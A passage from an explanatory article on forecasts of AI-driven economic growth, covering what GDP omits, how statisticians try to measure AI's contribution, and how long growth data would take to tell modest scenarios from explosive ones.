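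Better health may be the largest benefit that GDP leaves out. According to Conversable Economist's summary, Jones's journal article raises the possibility that AI-based research will give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life. GDP would include the price of the medicines and the output of people who worked longer, but not the value of the extra years themselves. A forecast of 2.5 per cent growth is therefore compatible with AI improving people's lives enormously.

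Statisticians also struggle to identify AI in the accounts. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* describes work by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels on this problem. Their main estimates suggest that AI has raised productivity, but the result is less robust when they change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

The forecasts of explosive growth are forecasts of GDP, so these omissions do not count in their favor. If AI made many more things free, the economy might change a great deal while GDP grew slowly, and MacAskill's side would still lose the bet.

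### When the data will separate the forecasts

Korinek and colleagues start all three of their scenarios from the same position in mid-2026, and the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. So an economy heading for 15 per cent growth in 2030 would look nearly the same today as one heading for 2.4 per cent.

Ordinary fluctuations in GDP growth make small effects very hard to detect. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to AI, detecting a rise of 3.4 points, as in the substantial scenario, could take a single year. Detecting a rise of 0.4 points, as in the modest scenario, would take about 56 years, and detecting Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take more than 1,800. GDP data could therefore be enough to confirm the large forecasts fairly quickly, but not to confirm the small ones within a practical period.

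The inputs to the forecasts should indicate which scenario is right earlier than GDP does. In late 2025 only 18 per cent of American firms used AI, and most of those used it for a few tasks. If AI was doing an eighth of all work by 2029, the modest scenario would be wrong however fast GDP grew that year. Labour's share of income could also help distinguish the scenarios, since it falls from 60 per cent to 56 in the substantial scenario and to 45 in the extreme one. GDP growth above 5 per cent in a year that did not follow a recession would be hard to reconcile with the forecasts near the top of the table, since the fastest year of the 1990s boom reached only 4.7 per cent.
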